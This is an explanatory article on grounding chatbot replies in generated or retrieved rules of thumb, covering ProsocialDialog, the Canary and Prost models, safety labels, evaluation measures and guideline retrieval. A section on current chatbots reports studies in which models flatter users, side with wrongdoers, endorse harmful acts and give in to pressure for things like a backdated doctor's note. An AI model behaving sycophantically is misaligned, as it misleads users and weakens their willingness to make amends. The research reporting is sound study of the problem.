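# Grounding chatbot replies in generated rules of thumb

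## What a rule of thumb is and why a chatbot might need one

Rule-of-thumb grounding uses a short social norm, such as "You should look out for others", to guide a chatbot's reply. A program writes or looks up a norm relevant to what the user has just said, and the chatbot then composes a reply that fits it. The method's designers developed it between 2020 and 2023, mostly for conversations in which a user mentions doing something harmful, cruel or reckless.

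These chatbots run on language models, neural networks trained on a large body of text to predict the next word. They generate replies one word at a time, so their replies tend to resemble those in the training text. This resemblance caused much of the trouble with the chatbots of that period.

### Agreeable chatbots and the early remedies

Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *PROSOCIALDIALOG*, gave three well-known models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's BlenderBot and OPT, the sentence "I saw someone overdose and didn't tell anyone". All three replies condoned the silence. The researchers blamed training conversations in which people mostly agree with each other. To check, they ran a sentiment classifier (a program that labels text as positive, negative, ambiguous or neutral) over the standard conversation datasets of the time, and found an agreeable tone and very little pushback.

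Politeness was only part of the cause. Much of the raw text for these models came from the discussion site Reddit, where people agreed more often with offensive comments than with inoffensive ones. For *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers label 2,000 Reddit threads for offensiveness and for whether each reply agreed with what came before. Of the human replies to offensive comments, 42% agreed, compared with 13% of the replies to inoffensive ones. Baheti and colleagues suspect that people who dislike an offensive comment rarely bother to answer it, so more of the replies come from people who agree with it. GPT-3 and DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on 147 million Reddit threads, also agreed with offensive comments almost twice as often as with safe ones. The crowd workers often disagreed with one another about stance, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but an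 automatic count over five million threads found the same pattern among human users. DialoGPT's makers had removed threads with offensive phrases from its training text, which got rid of most of the swearing but not the tendency to agree with the speaker.

The usual safeguard was a safety classifier, a second program that reads a message and marks it safe or unsafe. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook's researchers added one to a chatbot. The classifier checks both the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply, and if it marks either unsafe, the system sends a canned reply instead. One version was an apology that began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say". Another changed the subject by asking "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" and then naming a topic drawn at random from a list of 1,087. *PROSOCIALDIALOG* criticised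 this approach in 2022, and *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes the public BlenderBot 3 still switching to a canned response whenever a classifier judged its draft unsafe.

Xu and colleagues note that a classifier that flags too much spoils the conversation, and one that flags too little lets toxic language through. Context also matters, because a remark that looks innocent alone can be vicious as an answer to the one before it. Kim and colleagues add that a crude filter can shut down ordinary talk about race or gender, often silencing the people with the most reason to raise the subject. Even if a classifier caught the overdose sentence, which contains no slur or threat, it would output only a yes or a no, which doesn't tell the chatbot what to say.

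A canned reply gives the chatbot something to say, but it isn't specific to the conversation. Xu and colleagues conceded that a chatbot that dodges every turn is inoffensive but far from engaging. If someone admits to walking away from an overdose and the chatbot offers to chat about a random topic, that person learns nothing about what to do next time.

Newer models had begun to give evasive replies even without canned text. When Kim and colleagues fed offensive Reddit comments to BlenderBot 2 and Instruct GPT-3 (a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions), the models seldom agreed, but about 95% and 90% of their replies, respectively, took no stance. A neutral reply to an offensive remark can still be taken as consent. Kim and colleagues wanted what they called a prosocial reply, one that encourages the other speaker to follow social norms and benefit others.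 They gave the chatbot a sentence to base that reply on.

### The parts of a rule of thumb

A rule of thumb judges an action in one sentence that makes sense to someone who has not read the conversation. The format comes from *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), in which Forbes, Hwang and colleagues collected 292,000 rules by asking crowd workers what norms came to mind for 104,000 everyday situations. The rules describe what people in English-speaking North America tend to find acceptable, and Forbes and colleagues do not present them as correct ethics.

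A rule of thumb, such as "It is wrong to scare your children", combines a judgment ("It is wrong") with an action ("to scare your children"). Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022), who present a collection of moral judgments on chatbot replies in *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, add that a rule should be general but detailed enough for a reader to understand out of context. "That was wrong" fails because it names no action, and "Parents sometimes scare their children" fails because it contains no judgment. "He shouldn't have done that to her" makes no sense without the story. A rule can also be too narrow. Forbes and colleagues accept a rule against being selfish but reject one about refusing to share your mac'n'cheese with your younger brother, since it would hardly ever apply again.

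Several rules of thumb usually fit the same situation, and some of them conflict. The format doesn't determine which one a chatbot should follow, so a well-formed rule can still be the wrong one to use. Ziems and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that is asked whether it smokes marijuana illegally and answers that it does so to relax. Both "Breaking the law is wrong" and "It's okay to try recreational drugs" apply to that answer. For the situation of punching a friend who stole from you, Forbes and colleagues list a rule against injuring people and another that allows you to want revenge.

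The rule is also different from the reply. *A Survey on Proactive Dialogue Systems* (Deng, Lei and colleagues, 2023) points out that a generated rule may not be a suitable reply on its own, and a chatbot that only recited rules would sound preachy. In the overdose conversation that Kim and colleagues use as their model, the second speaker first asks, "Why didn't you tell someone about this?", and gives advice based on the rule "You should look out for others" only in a later turn.

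### Two routes to a reply

Let *c* be the dialogue context, meaning the conversation so far, *u* the reply, and *r* a rule of thumb. Then p(u | c) is the probability that a model assigns to the reply *u* given *c*.

A response-only model learns p(u | c) directly. It trains on many contexts with a good reply to each, and it learns to write replies like those. The alternative is to write the rule first. A rule generator reads the context and writes a rule, which is p(r | c), and a model then reads the rule together with the context and writes the reply, which is p(u | r, c). The product of the two is the probability of getting that rule and that reply together:

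p(u, r | c) = p(r | c) × p(u | r, c)

A single network can write the rule and then the reply. Kim and colleagues trained their chatbot, Prost, to do this, and trained a second version on replies alone. The rule can also come from a separate generator (theirs was called Canary), a stored collection or a person. Tests often supply the gold rule, the one a human annotator chose or wrote for that conversation, to see how well the reply step works with ideal input.

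There is a simple reason to doubt that the detour gains anything. Adding up over all the rules that a generator might write gives back the original quantity:

p(u | c) = Σᵣ p(r | c) × p(u | r, c)

A response-only model with enough data and capacity could in principle produce the same replies as a model that generates a rule of thumb first. A rule that a model derives from the context also adds no facts about the conversation.

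The case for explicit rules is therefore practical. Training on rules shows a model why a reply takes the position it does, while a model trained only on replies has to infer the reason. Kim and colleagues compare the procedure to chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They also kept Canary separate from Prost so that developers could update the rules when norms change without retraining the whole chatbot. A rule from a person or a separately trained generator can also add a judgment that the reply model would not have made. The size of these benefits has to be measured, and it may well shrink as reply models improve.

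### Measuring rules and replies

Perplexity and BLEU are two of the four measures used repeatedly in the experiments. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a human-written text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model assigns to each word or word fragment, so a score of 6 means the model is about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among six equally likely options. Lower scores are better. BLEU measures how many of the words and short word sequences in a generated text also occur in a human reference text, on a scale from 0 to 100. BLEU-4 uses sequences of up to four words.

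F1 combines precision and recall in one number, 2PR / (P + R), where 1 is perfect. For a classifier, precision P is the share of the cases it flags that are correct, and recall R is the share of true cases that it flags. The best detector of offensive comments in *Just Say No* had an F1 of 0.71. For generated text, F1 measures word overlap with a reference text.

In a head-to-head evaluation, judges see two replies to the same context and pick the better one or call a tie. Kim and colleagues used 400 test conversations and asked judges to compare the replies on how prosocial, engaged, respectful and coherent they were, and on overall quality.

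The judges' choices deserve the most weight. BLEU and F1 measure similarity to one particular human answer, but a message can have many good answers that share no words, such as "You should have called 911" and "Next time, please ring for an ambulance." Every version of Prost scored below 5 out of 100 on BLEU-4. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts someone else's text and is a poor guide to what the model writes on its own. Head-to-head results are also limited, since the winner of a pair may still be a poor reply.

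### Whether current chatbots still side with the user

Chatbots do give way to users, though the newest do so less often than older ones did. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to flatter, agree with or validate the user too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, among them GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had voted against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, although this figure leaves out the many replies that took no explicit position.

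Cheng and colleagues had 800 people talk to a chatbot about a real quarrel of their own. Afterwards, people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right, and about 10% less willing to make amends, than people whose chatbot had pushed back. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, so a developer who trains on user ratings will tend to get a more sycophantic chatbot.

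Later models are still sycophantic. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave similar posts to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, both on the consumer websites and through the developer interfaces. Three of the four were more sycophantic on the websites. ChatGPT's overall rate was 82% on its website and 64% through the developer interface. These rates include gentle phrasing and sympathy, which are often just good manners. In a stricter test, they gave the model each quarrel twice, once from each side, and counted how often it cleared both parties. DeepSeek did so in 43% of quarrels on its website and 82% through the developer interface.

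*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) tested 38 models on short scenes in which a user applies pressure, for instance by begging for a backdated doctor's note. The oldest third of the models gave in 43% of the time, while those released since mid-2025 gave in 23% of the time. The cause of the improvement is uncertain because each scene had only one wording and newer models differ from older ones in size as well as training.

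Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, come closest to addressing whether a chatbot needs a rule. They gave seven models the same 200 posts from the quarrel forum, once as a story about a narrator and once as a message from the user. In their example, a juror recognises the defendant as an old college bully, keeps quiet about it and pushes for a conviction. The model's reply describes this as highly unethical and possibly illegal when the juror is the narrator, but when the juror is the user, the reply is that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial.

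Across the posts, the models dropped between 28% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46% (Llama 3.3) of the critical judgments they had made about the narrator in their replies to the user, and GPT-5 dropped 41%. Shifts towards a harsher verdict were rare. This suggests that the models can often supply the norm but leave the judgment out of the reply. Writing the rule down first might help them apply it, or the reply might still soften it. The size of the gap is open to question, because the prompt about the narrator asked for an evaluation, while the user's message made no specific request.

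## The ProsocialDialog training conversations

Kim and colleagues built ProsocialDialog in 2022 because there was no large collection of conversations in which one person says something troubling and the other responds well. It contains 58,137 English conversations, with 331,362 turns and 160,295 different rules of thumb. GPT-3 wrote the troubling lines, and paid crowd workers wrote the replies, basing each on one or two rules.

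### How a conversation came about

Each conversation started from a short description of something a person did or believes. About 62% of these descriptions, or some 36,000, came from Social Chemistry, the collection of everyday situations and norms that supplied the rule format. Another 21% came from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which pairs offensive online posts with notes on the stereotype each one implies. The remaining 17% came from ETHICS, a test of whether language models can recognise wrongdoing in short scenarios.

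Some of the descriptions are based on real people's accounts of their own lives. For example, Kim and colleagues' public repository for the dataset shows part of a conversation about threatening a classmate and lists its source as a post on r/AmITheAsshole, the forum that researchers later used to measure sycophancy.

GPT-3 drafted the first three turns. Given a few worked examples and a new situation, it rewrote the situation as a conversational remark. It then wrote a question the listener could ask in return and the first speaker's answer. Workers could correct these drafts. A worker then wrote the listener's replies, and GPT-3 continued to write the turns of the person causing concern. The conversations average 5.7 turns.

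Each worker had to read the conversation so far and pick one or two rules from a list, or write new ones if none fitted, before writing a reply based on them. This order affects what a model can learn from the data. If workers had written the reply first, they could have attached any rule that sounded right afterwards, and it would have explained little about the reply.

Kim and colleagues used GPT-3 to write the problematic lines for two reasons. No large collections of human conversations with prosocial replies existed, and asking people to write tens of thousands of cruel, racist or reckless remarks could have harmed the writers. GPT-3 produced such remarks readily but was too agreeable to be relied on for the replies.

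Because a machine writes the troubling speaker's lines, some are cruder than what people usually say about themselves. The speaker in the classmate conversation, for example, says, "I just want to make someone else's life miserable." Most people who describe a quarrel to a chatbot defend or at least explain what they did, and ProsocialDialog may give a model less training on such conversations than the size of the collection suggests.

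Workers also proofread the conversations, and Kim and colleagues then ran two rounds of validation in which other workers looked for faults. They sent 13.9% of the conversations back for new annotation after the first round and 3.5% after the second. The drop suggests that the first round caught most of the faults the checkers could recognise. It doesn't show that the remaining rules were right, because a coherent, polite reply can still rest on a norm that many people would reject.

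ProsocialDialog has almost one distinct rule for every listener reply, and there are about 165,700 such replies, half of all turns. Each reply has one or two rules, so a rule can appear only about twice on average. Many rules are presumably rewordings of the same idea, such as "You should look out for others" and "It's good to look out for others." A model trained on this data has to learn to phrase a suitable rule for each conversation, rather than memorise a short list of norms.

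### How workers tried to keep the other speaker listening

Kim and colleagues built three strategies from psychology and communication research into the task, because a correct rule is of little use if the person it concerns stops listening.

- Ask a question first. Someone who has just admitted to something shameful is likely to become defensive if the reply is a verdict. A question signals interest and may also bring out facts that change the picture.
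- Show empathy. The reply should acknowledge how the speaker feels, even when it disapproves of what the speaker did or plans to do.
- Offer an alternative. Telling people that they are wrong leaves them to work out what to do, while a suggestion gives them something they can act on.

GPT-3's opening question uses the first strategy in every conversation, as in the overdose example. Workers could use the other two strategies as guides when turning a rule into a reply.

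Workers had to start from a rule of thumb, and a rule that begins with "It's wrong to" tends to lead the writer to pass judgment. The strategies were meant to offset this effect of the method, but each worker decided whether to follow them, and the collection contains both gentle and blunt replies.

### Labels for what the chatbot should do

Besides the rules, the collection has a safety label for each of the troubling speaker's turns. Earlier datasets mostly labelled the content of a message, for example as toxic or harmless. Kim and colleagues asked workers instead what the situation required of the listener:

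- *Casual* covers small talk and other harmless conversation. The listener can answer normally.
- *Needs caution* covers remarks that may be unethical, rude, biased or otherwise problematic. The listener should respond with care and encourage better behaviour.
- *Needs intervention* covers cases in which words are not enough, such as a medical emergency or immediate danger. People have to step in, and the listener should direct the speaker to them, for instance by urging a call to the emergency services.

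The offensiveness of a message is often a poor guide to the response it needs. "I've taken all of my sleeping pills" contains nothing offensive but needs the most urgent response, while a nasty joke about a colleague needs only a careful answer. Labeling messages by offensiveness would wrongly rank the joke as the more serious of the two.

Three workers labelled each context and wrote down their reasons, for a total of about 497,000 votes. Kim and colleagues combined the three votes for each context into one of five final labels. If no worker asked for intervention, the label depended on the number of votes for caution: *casual* for none, *possibly needs caution* for one, *probably needs caution* for two, and *needs caution* for three. The fifth label is *needs intervention*. A simple majority vote would have labelled a context *casual* when two workers voted casual and one voted for caution,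 and the data would not have recorded the third worker's doubt.

There was plenty of doubt to preserve. The workers' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49. This measure compares the disagreement that occurred, Dₒ, with the disagreement one would expect from chance, Dₑ:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the workers disagreed about half as much as random labelling would have produced. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised against drawing even tentative conclusions below 0.667. By that standard the labels are weak evidence about single conversations, although they can still be useful as a record of how people's opinions differ. Any model trained to predict them is limited in the same way, and some of its apparent mistakes will be cases where people would also have disagreed.

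### One exchange in detail

In the classmate conversation, the listener advises the speaker against hurting the classmate. In the last exchange, which starts at the fifth turn, the speaker rejects this advice, claims not to care what people think, and adds, "Maybe I should instead threaten him with this."

Three workers saw the same context. One chose *needs caution* because the speaker doesn't care about hurting the other person. The other two chose *needs intervention*, and both cited the plan to threaten the classmate. One of these two also noted that the speaker had ignored the earlier advice, which the fifth turn alone doesn't show. The final label was *needs intervention*, so two of three votes were enough here.

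The turn comes with two rules of thumb, "It's wrong to threaten someone" and "You should look out for others." The first rule forbids the plan, so the listener begins with "You need to stop this." Following the second, the listener says the classmate may have medical difficulties, so the speaker should try to help him instead. The reply ends by restating the second rule almost word for word, adding that it applies when people are having trouble.

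Of the three strategies, the reply offers an alternative but asks no question. It shows empathy for the classmate but doesn't acknowledge what the speaker might be feeling. It also doesn't act on its own label. Two workers thought the situation called for human intervention, but the listener doesn't suggest telling a teacher or a parent. The label and the reply are separate annotations, so a model that learns from both can learn to label a situation correctly and still give a reply that doesn't act on the label.

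Kim and colleagues trained both Canary and Prost on such records.

### What later collections changed

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EthicMind*, tested a chatbot framework on conversations from ProsocialDialog, but found the 2022 safety labels too coarse for their purpose. The same label could cover conversations that call for different replies. A direct warning suits a plan to commit a serious crime, for example, while someone facing a moral dilemma may be better served by a discussion of the pros and cons. The researchers sampled over 1,000 conversations, sorted them into six types, including illegal conduct, moral dilemmas and harmful habits, and kept 298, or about 50 of each.

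Li, Subramanian and colleagues (2023) built a new collection, *NormDial*, by generating conversations in Chinese and English from a small set of norms that experts had annotated. They labelled each turn by whether it kept to a norm or broke it. The labels show where a conversation goes wrong, but they don't cover how the speakers might put things right.

*NormGenesis* (Hong, Choi and Kim, 2025) addressed that gap with 10,800 conversations in English, Chinese and Korean. It started from a fixed set of norms, whereas ProsocialDialog started from a situation and had a worker find a rule to fit it. The norms fell into twelve categories, such as apologies, requests and condolences, with ten specific norms per category in each language. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote a scenario for a norm, then a fuller description of the situation, then the conversation. People corrected sample scenarios for the model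 to imitate and checked the labels, but the model wrote both sides of the dialogue, including the lines that people wrote in ProsocialDialog.

A third of the conversations follow the norm, a third break it, and the remaining third are of a new type, in which a speaker breaks a norm and then repairs the damage. In one English example, a student called Alex interrupts a professor, Dr. Patel, during a seminar. Dr. Patel calmly points out that she had not finished. Alex apologises, then apologises more fully after she explains that everyone needs room to speak. She thanks Alex, and the discussion continues. Every spoken turn has a label for whether it follows the norm, another for its function (such as apology, criticism or suggestion) and a short explanation.

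The listener in ProsocialDialog tries to change the other speaker's behaviour. NormGenesis also shows what a successful change looks like from the offender's side, which is useful for a chatbot that has itself caused offence. However, its subject matter is much milder than ProsocialDialog's. It covers bad manners, such as interrupting a professor or arriving late for a meeting, and none of its twelve categories includes anything like leaving someone to die of an overdose.

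Fixing the norms in advance also caused some odd matches. Hong and colleagues had a model adapt the English norms to correspond to the Korean ones. Korean apologies often involve a bow, so the norm behind the seminar conversation is that Americans need not bow to older people when they apologise. Alex doesn't bow, but that has little to do with what went wrong. A worker who started from the conversation would more likely have chosen a rule against interrupting people.

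Hong and colleagues used ProsocialDialog to test their own data, NormGenesis, on harder material. They trained one copy of GPT-4o-mini on NormDial and another on an equal amount of NormGenesis, then had each continue 100 ProsocialDialog conversations in which someone had broken a norm. Judges who did not know which model was which preferred the one trained on NormGenesis in 82% of cases. This result favours NormGenesis but doesn't isolate the effect of its repair conversations. NormDial has none, but it also differs from NormGenesis in other ways, and Hong and colleagues did not train a model on NormGenesis without the repair conversations. They also tested no model trained on ProsocialDialog itself, so the test doesn't show whether the machine-written replies of 2025 improve a chatbot more than the human-written ones of 2022.

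All of these collections depend on invented dialogue. Sahu, Som and colleagues (2025) object in *MINDS* that such dialogue misses how norms play out over the turns of a real conversation. Their own collection has 31 conversations that mix Mandarin or Spanish with English, and several annotators agreed on the norm and on whether the speaker followed it. It is closer to natural speech and can be used to test a model, but it is far too small to replace ProsocialDialog as training data.

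## Generating or retrieving the rule

In ProsocialDialog, a crowd worker chose or wrote the rule before writing the reply. A chatbot that talks to the public needs a program to supply the rule. The program can generate a rule, as Canary does, or retrieve one from a store that people or models filled beforehand.

### How Canary turns a conversation into a rule

Canary takes in the dialogue context and writes a single string, which starts with a marker for the safety label. For small talk, the label is *casual*, the string contains only the marker, and the chatbot replies without a rule. For any other label, one or more rules of thumb follow the marker, separated by commas. Kim and colleagues give an example in which the marker for *needs caution* is followed by "It is wrong to call 911 just for fun."

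If *s* is the safety label, Canary learns the probability of the label and the rule together:

p(s, r | c) = p(s | c) × p(r | s, c)

Canary generates the label before the rule, so the rule depends on the label. If it labels a troubling remark as casual, it generates no rule. Kim and colleagues found that it flagged some casual conversations as troubling and generated unnecessary rules for them, and that some of its rules had nothing to do with the conversation.

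Canary is built on T5-large, a Google language model that takes text as input and generates text. Before training on ProsocialDialog, three versions of it started from different sources of moral judgments. One trained on Social Chemistry, another trained on the Moral Integrity Corpus, and the third started from Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. The training data also included three collections of ordinary friendly conversation, to give Canary plenty of harmless contexts. ProsocialDialog had four times the weight of each collection. Training took 23 hours on one graphics processor.

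These are the 2022 results on ProsocialDialog's test conversations, with BLEU-4 and F1 out of 100:

| Model | Label accuracy | BLEU-4 | F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 68.4% | 9.6 | 32.3 | 8.8 |
| Plain T5-large | 73.4% | 16.1 | 38.9 | 5.9 |
| Canary (Social Chemistry) | 73.1% | 16.3 | 39.2 | 5.4 |
| Canary (Moral Integrity Corpus) | 74.0% | 16.2 | 41.2 | 5.3 |
| Canary (Delphi) | 77.1% | 16.5 | 43.3 | 5.3 |

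The Delphi variant did best on every measure except perplexity, where it tied with another variant. The extra moral training helped less than the choice of base model. Switching from GPT-2 to plain T5 raised BLEU-4 by 6.5 points, while adding Delphi's judgments raised it by only 0.4. The Social Chemistry variant was slightly worse at labelling than plain T5, perhaps because Social Chemistry describes situations in short phrases and contains no conversations.

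The best variant also inherits Delphi's judgments, which are contested. Ziems and colleagues cite critics who found it misleading to give one model's judgments universal authority.

Canary's 77.1% accuracy is hard to interpret. The workers disagreed over the labels, so 100% is unattainable, and Kim and colleagues don't say whether they scored Canary on the three basic classes or the five final labels. With five labels, confusing *possibly needs caution* with *probably needs caution* would count as an error, although it would hardly change what a chatbot should do.

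The scores for the rules are also hard to interpret, since BLEU and F1 only measure how closely a rule matches the worker's wording. Kim and colleagues did not ask people to rate the rules directly, but Ziems and colleagues did.

### Rules that are relevant on average

The rule generator of the Moral Integrity Corpus takes a question and a chatbot's answer as input, which differs from the input to Canary's, and generates a rule that explains what is right or wrong about the answer. Ziems and colleagues trained the language models GPT-2, T5 and BART to do this. For comparison, they also tested two ways of copying a rule from the training data. One picked a rule at random, and the other used a nearest-neighbour lookup to find the most similar exchange and copied one of its rules.

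Three workers rated each of 200 rules per system. They had to assume that the rule was true and say, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well it applied to that particular answer. These were the average ratings:

| Source of the rule | Relevance |
|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.03 |
| GPT-2, beam search | 4.03 |
| T5, beam search | 4.02 |
| T5, random sampling | 3.71 |
| Nearest-neighbour lookup | 3.65 |
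| T5, greedy | 3.57 |
| Random rule | 2.37 |

The decoding method made a large difference. Greedy decoding takes the most likely next word at every step. Beam search, here with three beams, keeps three partial sentences at each step and picks the sentence that is most likely as a whole. Only beam search clearly beat retrieval, which copies a rule from a similar exchange. With greedy decoding, T5 did slightly worse than retrieval.

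BART's rules scored between 2.30 and 2.44 for relevance, hardly better than random ones, even though raters found them the most fluent of all. A well-written rule can therefore be irrelevant to the conversation, and checking its grammar or format won't catch the problem.

Ziems and colleagues also report that the best T5 model wrote irrelevant rules, with a relevance below 2, nearly 28% of the time. This is difficult to square with an average of 4.02. If 28% of the rules had scored 1 and all the others a perfect 5, the average would have been only 3.88:

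0.28 × 1 + 0.72 × 5 = 3.88

However, the score of each rule is presumably the average of three ratings. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 average 1.67, which is still below 2. If 28% of the rules scored 1.67, the others would have to average about 4.93:

0.28 × 1.67 + 0.72 × 4.93 ≈ 4.02

Both figures can therefore be true if nearly all of the model's rules were either almost perfect or clearly irrelevant. Such a split would be unusual, and Ziems and colleagues don't publish the distribution of the ratings. They may have counted irrelevant rules in some other way. With a cut-off of 3, for example, the remaining rules would have needed to average only about 4.5.

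Whatever the exact share, a high average can hide many failures, and a chatbot's user sees the effect of one rule at a time. It is less clear that the model fails more often than people do, because the human rules had the same average and Ziems and colleagues don't say how many of those scored below 2.

Some of the failures probably occur because the exchanges are difficult. In one example, a person asks a chatbot about its latest romantic interest, and it answers that it has discovered how much it loves its sister. Neither the question nor the answer is objectionable alone, so a model has to combine them to identify the norm that applies. Ziems and colleagues tested a GPT-2 model trained only on Social Chemistry's situations. Its rules scored 3.68 for relevance, about the same as the lookup, and only 64% were well formed.

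### Looking up a guideline

The lookup in the Moral Integrity Corpus compares an exchange with other exchanges, not with the rule itself, so it needs a large collection of conversations that already have rules attached. *Dialguide* (Gupta, Liu and colleagues, 2022) removes this requirement by describing in each rule the conversations it applies to. Each guideline has a condition and an action, in the form "if x, then y". One pairs the condition "If someone talks about why staying informed is important" with the action "agree with them and elaborate".

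Crowd workers wrote the guidelines for conversations from ProsocialDialog and from BlendedSkillTalk, a collection of friendly chat. The instructions encouraged them to write general guidelines, for example with the condition "learning a musical instrument" rather than "learning piano", so that the guideline would also cover the violin.

Retrieval then works in two stages:

1. A fast search picks out candidates. One method, BM25, counts the words that the condition and the conversation share. Another, DPR, turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looks for lists that are close together.
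2. A slower model, the reranker, reads the conversation and one condition together and scores how well they match. It does this for every candidate and sorts them by score.

In the full system, BM25 and DPR each retrieve 100 candidate guidelines, and the chatbot uses one chosen at random from those that the reranker scores above 98%.

Gupta and colleagues tested retrieval on 1,011 conversations from the friendly chat. Each conversation had ten candidate guidelines, of which workers had marked about three on average as relevant. The best reranker placed 78.1% of the relevant guidelines in its top three (Recall@3), compared with 66.0% for the best version of DPR and 30.8% for BM25. The reranker did best when trained on both the workers' judgments and about 33,000 machine-written pairs of conversation and guideline.

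The reranker's MAP@1, which scores only the first pick, was 37.5%. The measure divides the credit for a correct first pick by the number of relevant guidelines, so a correct pick earns only a third when there are three. The score therefore does not mean that the first pick was wrong in almost two out of three conversations.

Another of the reported scores, the mean reciprocal rank, shows how often the first pick was right. A conversation earns 1 if the first relevant guideline is in first place, 1/2 if it is in second place, 1/3 if it is in third, and so on. The reranker averaged 0.941. If *p* is the share of conversations with a relevant guideline in first place, the others earn at most 1/2 each:

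0.941 ≤ p + (1 − p) / 2

This gives p ≥ 0.882, so the first pick was relevant in at least 88% of the conversations.

The test was easier than real use because every conversation had at least one relevant guideline among its ten candidates, which isn't guaranteed in practice, and because the conversations were friendly chat. Gupta and colleagues report no retrieval scores for the conversations from ProsocialDialog, where workers marked fewer than two in ten candidates as relevant.

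### Why a condition makes a rule easier to find

A rule of thumb describes and judges an action, but a search for one starts from what the user said. "You should look out for others" has almost nothing in common with "I saw someone overdose and didn't tell anyone", and it fits thousands of other conversations about equally well. A condition such as "If someone admits to ignoring an emergency" describes the kind of message the search has to match, so Gupta and colleagues use only the condition for retrieval.

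A condition also limits where the rule applies. "Breaking the law is wrong" and "It's okay to try recreational drugs" conflict as general statements, but a developer could give each its own condition to decide in advance which one a chatbot uses for a given question. Gupta and colleagues argue that rules of thumb are harder to select because they lack conditions, though they did not run their retrieval test on rules of thumb.

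Later work on AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, supports the argument. *Decision Context* (2026) describes a memory of rules for such agents. Some of the rules concern format, such as including "USD" with prices, and their wording doesn't resemble the requests they apply to, so searching by meaning misses them once the store is large. The paper suggests tagging each rule by type when saving it and retrieving the formatting rules another way. Advice such as "ask a question before giving a verdict" would have the same problem in a chatbot's store, because it applies to nearly every troubling conversation but its wording doesn't resemble them.

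A good condition can still be hard to apply over a long conversation. *Attentive Reasoning Queries* (2025) stores guidelines as a "when" part and a "then" part, and a language model scores how well each one fits the conversation so far. Guidelines that score 6 or more become active. The model also has to decide whether the action is one-off or continuing, because a system that only matched conditions could ask the same question at every turn. An instruction to keep a certain tone applies for as long as the condition holds, while an instruction to ask what happened usually needs following only once, unless the condition stops being true and then becomes true again.

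### Coverage, editing and error

The main advantage of a generator is that it can write a rule for a situation nobody anticipated. This mattered often in ProsocialDialog, where workers wrote about 60% of the rules themselves even though they could pick from a list of candidates, most of them related to the situation that opened the conversation.

*NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that retrieval can make replies less likely to include the expected norms when the store covers too little. The paper studies cultural norms, such as expectations about clothing that may matter when someone asks for sunscreen advice in a particular country. Its store held 2,016 short texts based on 610 norms. For each question, a search gave the three closest texts, whether or not they fitted, to a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, which wrote the reply. On one set of questions from the CultureBank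 collection, between 45% and 50% of replies included at least one expected norm, compared with 81.3% when the model answered without retrieval. This is a hard test for retrieval because the store was not built for those questions, but users will also ask a developer's chatbot questions that its store was not built for.

When the store covers the subject, the difference between generating and retrieving can be small. Gupta and colleagues had people judge the guidelines their systems used for 100 friendly conversations. The judges found 97.3% of the generated guidelines and 95.3% of the retrieved ones relevant, a difference too small to show that either method is better.

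Retrieval makes the rules much easier to edit. A developer can add, delete or reword a guideline without retraining a model, and can read the whole store before releasing the chatbot. Canary can be updated separately from the chatbot, but it has no list of rules to edit. To change a rule, a developer has to collect new examples, retrain Canary and check that the old rule no longer appears. A generator prompted with instructions or a few examples is easier to change, but the developer still can't know in advance every rule it will write.

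The two methods also make different kinds of error. A generator can write a fluent rule that is irrelevant or that no person would endorse. A store contains only rules that somebody had the chance to approve, so retrieval typically errs by applying a reasonable rule to the wrong conversation. Setting a minimum score helps, because the system can then use no rule when none fits well enough.

*SPRI* (2025) adds a check to rule generation. A language model writes principles for a particular message, such as one from a person in distress, and a separate critic model checks whether they suit the message. The first model then revises them before any reply is written. This could catch many irrelevant rules, but it requires extra model calls. It will work less well where the two models share misconceptions.

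### How well current models find the right norm

Current models can predict everyday social norms well. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 555 Americans to rate, from 0 to 9, how appropriate a behaviour is in a given place, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. The study covered 555 combinations of behaviour and place, and each person rated 50. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 then estimated the average ratings, and its estimates were closer to them than any participant's own ratings were. GPT-5 did better than 97.8% of the participants, Gemini 2.5 Pro better than 98.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%.

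The comparison favours the models somewhat, because they had to predict an average while the people gave their own opinions. The models also made some large errors. GPT-4.5 predicted an average rating of 2.73 for reading in church, but people's actual average was 6.43. Different models tended to make the same mistakes, which is a problem for any system that uses one model to check another's rules.

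Rating a behaviour is also easier than finding a rule, because the question already names the behaviour. In a conversation, a model first has to notice that a norm is involved. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tests this with 38 invented group chats whose members follow an unstated rule. In one kind of group, for example, friends respond to bad news with a practical next step instead of sympathy. The model writes the next message, and another model judges whether it follows the rule.

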